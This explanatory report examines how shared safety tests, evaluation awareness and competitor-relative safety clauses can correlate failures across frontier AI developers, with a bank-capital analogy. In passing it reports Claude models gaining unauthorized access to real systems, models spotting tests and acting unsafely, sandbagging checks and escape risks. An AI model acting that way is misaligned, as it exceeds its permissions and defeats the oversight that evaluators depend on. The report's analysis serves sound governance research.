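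Developers' definitions of the thresholds are more alike than their decisions. The Frontier Model Forum compared the biological thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2025 and found "slight variations on the same core": whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or use biological weapons. The six companies fully agreed only that it is important to measure help for unskilled people. The thresholds listed for Amazon and Google DeepMind didn't mention help for trained biologists, so if AI was most dangerous when used by experts, those two companies could have missed the danger for the same reason.

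An outside evaluator can also repeat a mistake in setting up its tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same evaluation partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. All four incidents involved one company's models, but an evaluator with several clients could make the same mistake in each client's tests.

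### Five certificates and one faulty test

Suppose five developers each certify a 1 percent annual risk of a severe failure, but each test has a 10 percent chance of understating the risk tenfold. Each developer's expected risk is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9 percent, whether or not the developers share a test.

Let *B*(*p*) be the chance that at least three of the five fail if each fails independently with probability *p*:

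$$B(p) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

With one shared test, all five have a true risk of 1 percent or all five have a true risk of 10 percent, so

$$P(\text{three or more fail}) = 0.9\,B(0.01) + 0.1\,B(0.10) \approx 0.086\%$$

If the five developers use separate tests whose errors are independent, each fails independently with probability 1.9 percent, and the chance that three or more fail is *B*(0.019), or about 0.007 percent. Sharing one test makes this about thirteen times as likely. But it slightly lowers the chance of at least one failure, from 9.1 percent to 8.5 percent, as is usual when failures are correlated.

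This can happen even if the developers' systems share no flaw. Almost all of the 0.086 percent comes from the one case in ten where the test is wrong and every developer is running ten times the risk it certified.

Each company's compliance record would look the same whether or not all five companies used the same test. It would show only that the company ran an accepted test, found a risk of 1 percent and met its threshold. Even a careful auditor who checked each company separately could confirm that all five had applied the same test correctly without discovering that the test was faulty.

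A good safety record would be weak evidence that the shared test works. Five developers with a true risk of 10 percent each would have a 59 percent chance of getting through a year without any failure. After one such year, a regulator who knew that all five used the same test could lower its estimate of the chance that the test was faulty from 10 percent to about 6.5 percent. A company that considered only its own year without a failure could lower its estimate only to about 9.2 percent.

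### Failing to draw out a model's full ability

The example assumes that tests tend to understate risk. One reason to expect this is that a score shows only what a model did with the prompts, tools and computing power the testers gave it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites Apollo Research's observation that models that fail a task without tools often succeed with better elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability). *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's own result is a lower bound, because an outsider with better software or more computing power may get more out of the same model. In its safety framework, OpenAI treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*) and says it allows for the uncertainty.

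Poor elicitation can hide a model's abilities but can't create them, so it can only make test scores too low. Developers can share this error if they use the same software. Google DeepMind tested its models' research skills with a lightly modified version of METR's software for giving a model tools and organizing its work. If someone published much better software of this kind, every company that had relied on the old version might find that its scores were too low.

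Tests can also be too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. According to a forum post, *The perilous state of frontier AI*, METR also tried and failed that month to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work autonomously on software. Models from two leading developers thus reached the limits of one evaluator's methods at about the same time. By November, METR was reporting that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

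A test that is obviously too easy is less dangerous than one with a flaw nobody has noticed, because a company that knows about the problem can assume the worst. Meta did this when it couldn't rule out that, without safeguards, its Muse Spark model would contribute to biological or chemical attacks. Companies get no such warning about harms their tests don't cover. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that nobody using a fixed benchmark can detect a harm missing from it, however thoroughly they search, and found harmful behavior in a current open-weight model under non-English prompts that English benchmarks had missed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found that their definitions of harm were overwhelmingly Western and English-centric. Nobody had checked any of the benchmarks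 against data on real incidents, so the size of the error is unknown.

Other errors can lead a developer to overestimate a model's abilities. For example, a model that has seen the test questions in training will score too high.

### Models that recognize tests

Tests of how a model behaves, rather than what it can do, are also less reliable if the model can tell a test from real use, because it may behave better in the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, to 12 models and asked which were which. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50 percent. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*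 (2026) found the same ability in 37 open models from seven families, so it isn't limited to a few companies.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show that the models can recognize tests, but not that they think about this unprompted or act on it. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, has some evidence on behavior. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of episodes where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39 percent of other episodes. The other two open-weight models showed a difference in the same direction. But suspicion might not be the cause, because models may suspect a test mostly when a scenario is blatantly dangerous, and they might refuse those scenarios anyway. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where refusing might be correct, and then carried out the hazardous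 instruction. *SayDo* concludes that awareness of being tested doesn't appear to influence outcomes systematically.

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, the result can be uninformative even if it's unclear how recognition affects the model's behavior. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of how Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no egregious misalignment (clear pursuit of goals the developers didn't intend), but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think the result was much evidence either way. Apollo also tests models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and would have the same problem if those models recognized its scenarios too.

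Separate tests wouldn't remove this kind of problem. If models from every developer recognize artificial scenarios, five independently written tests may all understate risk. Many tests also use an AI model to grade answers, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that these graders favor models that resemble them. Suppose that half of each test's 10 percent chance of error comes from a cause that affects all five tests at once. The chance that three or more developers fail is then about 0.046 percent, which is just over half the chance with a single shared test and about seven times the chance with independent errors.

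### What METR's low-risk judgment rested on

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk from its models up to mid-July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

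Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

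If a model is thought safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, that judgment depends on capability tests. These are among the tests that developers share most, and METR itself finds them increasingly hard to carry out. This reason for thinking a model safe also weakens as models become more capable. Other developers that base their low-risk ratings on it would lose it at about the same time, provided their models remain close in ability.

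The evaluator's tests can support both a company's claim and the outside check on it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of models automating research. METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of the results of its own evaluations. That is sensible if those evaluations are sound, but a flaw in them would affect METR's view of every company it tests.

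### The case for common tests

Outsiders can hardly compare developers without common tests. The thresholds in the Frontier Model Forum's comparison all require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help to an attacker, but don't specify how much. OpenAI measured the help against tools available in 2021, while Anthropic measured it against online resources from 2023. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's, as with cyberattacks. A company that can choose its own test also has a reason to choose a lenient one.

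Shared tests are cheaper too, particularly when they involve experiments with people. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomized trial of whether AI models help novices with physical laboratory work relevant to a biological threat, and the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded it. Running a separate trial for each company would be expensive, and the number of biologists qualified to design and supervise such trials is limited. For a company with no tests of its own, a shared test is better than none. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of tests for dangerous capabilities in the documents on the flagship models of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral.

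People also find flaws sooner in a widely used test, because one developer's failure warns the others. If exactly one of the five developers in the example fails in the first year, the chance that their shared test was faulty rises from 10 to about 43 percent, so the other four have good reason to test again.

### More tests, hidden questions and safety margins

Developers can keep most of these benefits by sharing several tests instead of one. Suppose all five developers run the same two tests, which err independently, and go by the higher result. They then underestimate the risk only if both tests are wrong, which happens 1 percent of the time. The chance of at least one failure drops to 5.3 percent, and the chance of three or more to about 0.0095 percent. Giving each developer a single, separate test would make three or more failures slightly less likely, but at least one failure much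 more likely. With three shared tests, both probabilities would be lower than with five separate tests. Running several different tests on each model protects against a faulty test, even if all developers use the same set.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Both published their findings that August. The exchange covered only two companies, and the models were already on the market, so the results couldn't inform the decision to release them.

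The benefit depends on the tests having different weaknesses. Gaikwad proposes involving evaluators who work in different settings from the developers, since people who use a model in another language or profession will think of other harms. Unpublished questions address the narrower problem of memorized answers. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 350 virology questions that SecureBio had held back, which makes memorization less likely but doesn't stop the model from recognizing a test. Li and colleagues have published software that measures how easily models identify a given test, so developers could rewrite or drop the most obvious ones. For GPT-5, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and asked OpenAI to answer a checklist on whether the results could be misleading.

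Developers can also leave a safety margin between the measured risk and the threshold, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds. In the example, each developer's expected risk would return to 1 percent if they had to lower their measured risk to about 0.53 percent. Even with one shared test, the chance that three or more fail would then fall from 0.086 percent to about 0.014 percent. Halving each developer's risk reduces joint failures by much more than half, because a joint failure requires several developers to fail in the same year. But the right margin depends on how far a test might understate risk, and a margin on a hacking test's score gives no protection against a kind of attack the test leaves out.

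## Does judging risk against competitors raise the total?

Some safety frameworks let a developer weaken its safeguards if a competitor's similarly capable model has weaker ones. The reasoning is that the dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, so one more poorly protected model adds little to society's risk. If the reasoning is wrong, one company's weak safeguards can lower the standards of several others.

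Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks organizations had published by October 2025 explicitly or implicitly compare a model with competitors' models. The researchers work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London. They note that such comparisons are unusual in other industries. An airline, for example, could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by showing that more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

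### What the clauses allow

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has the most detailed clause. If another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It may do so only if it can rigorously confirm the facts and judges that the overall risk of severe harm won't rise meaningfully. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

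The clause may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It also gained practical importance in September, when OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, the first time it had given any model that rating (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). The rating requires stronger safeguards. Constantin reports that the new monitoring alone has a computing overhead of about 20 percent, so OpenAI could now save money by relaxing its protections.

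Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 applies the comparison to security, meaning protection against theft of a model's weights. The company may lower its recommended security level if a model's capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. An earlier version, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) quotes, allowed the comparison only with models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Dropping that condition loosened the clause. But Google DeepMind also dropped a broader sentence, under which its adoption of the protocols as a whole could depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

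In Meta's framework of February 2025, the comparison is part of the threshold. A model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if Meta and a competitor released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would be critical, because the scenario could still occur with only the other model. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with tools already available, which may include competitors' models.

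Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly toward global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the clause to cover any developer that passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It argued that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it loosened its restrictions on this basis, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation. In February 2026, it replaced the clause with a policy that depends on competitors in other ways.

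European rules are unclear on whether developers may judge risk against competitors. Williams and colleagues think the EU's Code of Practice seems to permit comparison with open models for security measures, but find it less clear whether it permits this for measures that prevent misuse or accidents.

### What a developer would have to establish

Williams and colleagues break the decision to relax safeguards into three judgments. The first is whether the competitor's model has crossed a capability threshold. This is hard to determine even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it still didn't know whether the model needed them. A company that is unsure about its own model can be cautious by assuming the model is dangerous, but making the same assumption about a competitor's model gives it a reason to relax its own safeguards.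 Competitors' announcements are unreliable because they may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests.

The developer then has to show that the competitor's mitigations are weaker. Companies keep some of their protections secret, and outsiders can't detect all of them from a model's behavior. Two companies may also use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own mitigations work.

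Finally, the developer has to judge that lowering its own mitigations wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. To do that, it needs to know what counts as a meaningful increase, which mitigations it could relax, and by how much. Without stated risk tolerances, which companies still lacked in 2025, there is no agreed threshold for a meaningful increase.

If a developer got each of these judgments right 80 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time. The errors probably aren't independent, because the same commercial pressure affects all three judgments. A company that wants to release a model quickly has a motive to think that its competitor's model is capable, the competitor's safeguards are poor and the added risk is small.

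### When the total would stay the same

Even with perfect information, the argument for relaxing safeguards works for some harms but not others. It is most plausible for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one unprotected model, a second such model may add little harm beyond what the first already does.

The total stays the same, though, only if attackers know about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. Attackers may stick with a famous model because they don't know that a more obscure one would help them. Moving from a company's online service to a model with published weights may require hardware and skill. And models with different strengths can be more dangerous together than any one alone.

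Suppose that 70 percent of would-be attackers know about a competitor's unprotected model and can use it, while the other 30 percent would try only the better-known model of a company that is considering removing its safeguards. If the company removes them, the number of attackers with effective help rises by about 43 percent. The argument for relaxing safeguards is therefore strongest when the competitor has published its model's weights, the model is famous and easy to run, and nobody can withdraw it.

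The risk of accidents, by contrast, grows with the number of people exposed. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice or encourages a suicidal user, its developer can't say that the user would have received the same answer elsewhere, because most users aren't looking for a harmful answer. Two companies with ten million users each and equally poor safeguards would cause about twice as many accidents as one. Williams and colleagues think that harms from AI's effects on institutions and incentives might also grow with each poorly protected model.

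They think the total risk is even less likely to stay the same for loss of control. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, a second, independent model with the same risk raises the chance of at least one escape to almost 2 percent. Several escaped systems might also exchange code or reinforce each other's harmful behavior.

### Sudden falls and small steps

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which competitor-relative clauses could erode safety standards even if every company judged its own contribution correctly. In the first, one company abandons its safeguards and the others follow so that they don't fall behind.

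Suppose five developers each have an independent 1 percent yearly risk of a severe failure with their safeguards and a 5 percent risk without them. If one developer drops its safeguards, the chance of at least one failure rises from 4.9 to 8.7 percent. If the other four respond by dropping theirs, it rises to 22.6 percent, so the four together add far more risk than the first did. The four could keep OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer by stopping at 4 percent each, but the chance of at least one failure would still be 19.3 percent. For misuse by attackers who all seek out the weakest model, the first developer would account for a much larger share of the increase.

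The other kind of erosion is gradual. Each company adds only a little risk, and nobody tracks the total. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and traces it to the choice of baseline against which new models are compared. A fixed baseline is the world at one date, such as 2023. A moving baseline is the world just before each new model's release, including the models that competitors have already released.

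In the table, an attack has a 2 percent chance of happening each year without AI. Five developers each want to release two models a year. Each release would add 0.4 percentage points to that chance, and the increases add up. Each developer observes a limit of 0.5 points.

| What the 0.5-point limit applies to | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Each release, compared with the moment before it | 6% | 14% |
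| All of one developer's releases since the start | 4% | 4% |
| All developers' releases since the start | 2.4% | 2.4% |

With the moving baseline, every release complies and total risk keeps rising. With the fixed baseline, each developer must stop after one release unless it finds mitigations that make the next one safer. But under a per-developer limit, total risk still depends on the number of developers. Only the limit on all developers together caps total risk, and it requires deciding which developers get to use the allowance.

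A moving baseline also lets a developer avoid a per-model limit by taking small steps. A single model that added 2 points would break the limit, but five successive models that added 0.4 points each could reach the same level without breaking it. Limiting the increase per year would prevent this for one developer, but ten developers could still raise the total ten times as fast as one.

The Frontier Model Forum also sees drawbacks to fixed baselines. A careful company could fall behind if others ignored the baseline, and a 2023 standard doesn't reflect threats that have since changed for reasons unrelated to AI. The Forum mentions that developers could instead commit to standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones, and share enough information about their safeguards to make the comparison possible. That would slow the erosion, but the commitment would still weaken if the industry's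 standards fell.

### When every developer adds little

Critics of marginal risk say it lets each company excuse itself by pointing to the others. There are only about three to ten frontier developers, depending on which companies are included. If they contribute equally, each accounts for between a tenth and a third of the total risk, so if the total is far too high, each company's share is still unacceptable.

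A reply to this objection is that the last developer to join may add much less than an equal share. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Whoever builds one first has a 10 percent chance of having made it safe, in which case the safe system prevents later disasters. The probability of catastrophe is then

$$(1 - 0.2^3) \times 0.9 \approx 89.3\%$$

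The total would be 72 percent with one developer and 86.4 percent with two. The first developer accounts for about four fifths of the three-developer total. The third adds only 2.9 percentage points, because the other two would very probably have built such a system anyway.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't necessarily excuse the third developer, because "first" and "third" are only an order of counting. The three developers are identical, so each can count the other two first and conclude that its own participation adds 2.9 points. If all three act on that conclusion, the chance of catastrophe is 89 percent, and none of them considers itself mainly responsible. If all three agreed to stop, the risk would fall to zero. Marginal risk can be a useful guide for a company that can't influence the others, but it is a poor one for a group that could act together. It also leaves out the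 possibility that an additional competitor makes the others hurry or makes an agreement harder to reach.

The example also depends on very high risks. With five independent developers at 1 percent each, the fifth adds 0.96 percentage points to the chance of at least one failure, which is nearly its full individual risk. That figure changes if the developers' failures are correlated. The table shows how much the chance of at least one failure would fall if any one of the five developers left.

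| Share of each developer's risk from a common cause | Chance that at least one fails | What each developer adds | Sum of the five additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 0.96 points | 4.8 points |
| A tenth | 4.5% | 0.87 points | 4.3 points |
| Half | 3.0% | 0.49 points | 2.5 points |
| All | 1.0% | 0 | 0 |

When all failures have a common cause, each of the five companies could truthfully report that it adds nothing to the chance of a failure, although that chance is 1 percent. Similarly, in the example with three developers, the risk is 72 percent whether there are three developers or one, if either all or none of them would build the dangerous system and their safety efforts succeed or fail together. Marginal risks become a worse guide to the total as developers share more. This applies to the chance of at least one failure. If harm is instead proportional to the number of failures,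 each developer adds its full 1 percent, however strongly the failures are correlated.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who became ill after being exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway because the others offered no protection either. Some jurisdictions nevertheless hold every mine liable. An AI company that relaxed a safeguard because of a competitor might be in a weaker position than the mines, since it had already acknowledged the risk by introducing the safeguard.

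### Anthropic's policy since 2026

Anthropic has gone further than other companies in judging risk against competitors, and has been more open about it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) holds that "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole" is what matters to society. The company rewrote the policy on this basis in version 3.0, published February 24, 2026. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

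In the earlier versions, Anthropic promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Those versions implied that the company would pause if it couldn't, although the clause on competitors allowed an exception. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's own plan is similar to the industry recommendation. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers, access controls and rewards for people who find jailbreaks. The two differ more for AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. The industry recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by a leading state couldn't use the model, or stolen weights, to cause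 a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematically test its models' behavior and improve its internal attempts to break its safeguards. It says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, add that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced a very expensive response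 or a pause.

The two GovAI researchers also describe a change in Anthropic's default. The company used to start from strict requirements, which it could relax if competitors were lax. It now starts from looser ones and tightens them if competitors are strict or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches might lead to similar decisions if Anthropic had perfect information about its competitors. But when its information is poor, it will usually stay at the default, so lowering the default matters more than it may seem.

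### Safeguards on the marginal-risk argument

Anthropic must meet additional requirements if it concludes that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk. It must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and mitigations, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide.

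These rules make it harder to use the argument quietly. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is limited. Readers of its reports could therefore learn that the industry's total risk was too high, which they couldn't learn from any per-developer threshold. But the requirements apply only after Anthropic has decided that the industry's risk is high. The new rules on marginal risk also have no equivalent of the old clause's promise, as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, to keep "more conservative safeguards than the other AI developer".

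The policy defines a marginal-risk argument as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The scope of the argument depends heavily on which risks count as unavoidable. The risk from a competitor's current model may be unavoidable if its weights are already public, but the risk from the competitor's next model may not be if regulation or an agreement could still stop it.

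### Commitments that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or will soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
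| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, with delays if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better mitigation that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably when system-wide risk is highest. One such competitor is enough, because the second commitment to delay requires evidence about every relevant competitor. The policy does say that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider it.

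The commitments may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research, while the earlier statement concerns a single model.

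### Would pausing alone help?

Anthropic's argument against promising to pause is that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in its policy that this situation has not yet arisen. Defenders of the change add that competitors just behind the leader might see its pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

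The example with three developers can show what this argument requires. Suppose one of the three is more careful, so that its system would be safe with probability *s* instead of 10 percent, and each developer is equally likely to be first. If the careful developer stays in the race, the probability of catastrophe is

$$0.992 \times \left(1 - \frac{s + 0.1 + 0.1}{3}\right)$$

If the careful developer drops out, the risk is 86.4 percent. Staying in is safer only if its chance of success, *s*, is above about 19 percent, nearly twice that of the others. Staying in lowers the risk to 82.7 percent if *s* is 30 percent, but raises it to 88.6 percent if *s* is 12 percent, because a third competitor makes it more likely that somebody builds the dangerous system.

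These invented numbers can't settle the dispute, but they show that being slightly more careful than the others isn't enough. Shared methods make the condition harder to meet, because a careful developer has less of an advantage when all developers rely on the same safety techniques. However, the formula leaves out that a careful developer may improve the others' chances by publishing its techniques.

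Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, relies on that kind of influence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which competitors adopt a company's safety practices because job applicants and customers reward those practices. He argues that a leading company can have more of this influence, but acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example leads other companies to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate. If he is right about the practices, spreading them wouldn't make up for the faster pace.

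Other critics argue that a developer is responsible only as long as it acts responsibly, so one that drops its precautions to keep up with a careless competitor has become less careful itself. Williams and Freund worry that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in return. An actual pause would also have been a credible signal of danger, which might have prompted governments to act. A report that the risk is too high is unlikely to have the same effect if the company proceeds anyway.

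They were less troubled by the change than some other critics, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They think that keeping the old promise and then invoking its exception would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't, and they prefer honesty about the constraint. But they also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and that by its own reasoning it should push harder for regulation.

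Companies have since shown that they will sometimes slow down alone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger monitoring and security in August 2026. By then, the company had paused parts of Astra's development. On November 30, Anthropic said it was delaying a new model's release by six weeks and limiting employees' use of it because its safeguards against misuse weren't yet good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the delay could be extended in January. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but he now wants legislation to slow development.

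A delay of a few weeks is evidence that competition doesn't force every company to release a model as soon as it is ready. It is much weaker evidence about the harder case, in which adequate security might take years to build and a competitor would overtake the company in the meantime.

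## What do bank regulation and insurance teach about correlated failure?

A bank with thousands of loans and a society with several AI developers face a similar risk that failures will happen together. Each borrower has a small chance of defaulting, or failing to repay, but a recession can make many default in the same year. Insurers face the same problem when one event leads many customers to file claims. Both industries have long estimated how much such bad years could cost, though bank regulators had to rethink their approach after the 2008 financial crisis.

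### Vasicek's model of loan defaults

How many loans default in a very bad year depends on how closely the borrowers' fortunes are linked. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, derived a formula for this. In his model, a borrower defaults if its assets end up worth less than it owes. How well borrower *i*'s assets do depends on

$$X_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,Y + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i$$

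Here *Y* is a common factor, such as the state of the economy, and *Z*<sub>i</sub> is luck that affects only borrower *i*. *Y* and all the *Z*<sub>i</sub> are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The parameter ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' asset values.

Let *p* be the average default probability, and let N(*x*) be the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*. For a given value of the common factor, each borrower defaults with probability

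$$p(Y) = N\!\left(\frac{N^{-1}(p) - \sqrt{\rho}\,Y}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

In a large portfolio, the borrowers' separate good and bad luck nearly cancels out, so *p*(*Y*) is also the share of loans that default that year.

Suppose the average default probability is 1 percent and the correlation is 0.2. In a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse, *Y* is −3.090. Since N<sup>−1</sup>(0.01) is −2.326,

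$$p(-3.090) = N\!\left(\frac{-2.326 + 0.447 \times 3.090}{0.894}\right) = N(-1.056) \approx 14.6\%$$

If the borrowers were independent, about 1 percent of a very large portfolio would default every year. With the correlation, fewer than 1 percent default in about 71 percent of years, and 0.5 percent default in a typical year. A bank that judged its risk by ordinary years would therefore underestimate it.

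The correlation of 0.2 is between the borrowers' asset values. The correlation between defaults is only about 0.02, which could easily be mistaken for independence in a small sample, but it makes the default rate in a one-in-a-thousand year almost fifteen times the average. With a correlation of 0.4 between asset values, about 32 percent of loans would default in such a year. Vasicek calculates that a bank would then need enough capital to cover 11.0 standard deviations of loss, compared with 3.1 if losses followed a bell curve.

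### When loan-by-loan charges add up

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. International rules for how much a bank must hold come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which explains its 2004 rules in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). The rules use Vasicek's model and are meant to ensure that capital covers losses in all but one year in a thousand, apart from expected losses, which a bank covers through interest and reserves. If the bank in the example recovers half the value of defaulted loans, it needs capital of about half the difference between 14.6 percent and 1 percent, or 6.8 percent of the amount lent. This leaves out an adjustment for how long the loans run.

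The capital a bank must hold against a loan depends only on that loan. The Basel Committee insisted on this because accounting for each bank's whole portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. Per-developer thresholds for AI likewise apply to each developer's risk separately, without regard to other developers.

*A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules* (Gordy, 2002) proves that such separate charges add up to the right total only if a single common factor causes all the correlation between borrowers and no loan makes up more than a tiny share of the portfolio.

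With one common factor, *Y*, and very many small loans, the bank's worst year is when *Y* is lowest, which is also the worst year for each loan. Each loan's expected loss in that year depends only on its own characteristics, so the bank can add up the losses. With several factors, the same loan can add more risk to one bank than to another. A loan to a Spanish company adds more risk to a bank that already lends mostly in Spain, because a Spanish slump would affect all those loans together. If a few loans make up most of the portfolio, the risks specific to each loan also no longer cancel out.

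Gordy considered the assumption of one common factor empirically untenable, because the world economy consists of many regional and industrial cycles, but he thought it acceptable for near-term reform of the rules. Bank regulators thus accepted limits set loan by loan, but built an explicit assumption about correlation into every limit. For a loan with a 1 percent chance of default, a bank must hold capital as if that chance were 14.6 percent. The AI thresholds that companies and governments have adopted so far include no comparable allowance for years in which several developers are in trouble.

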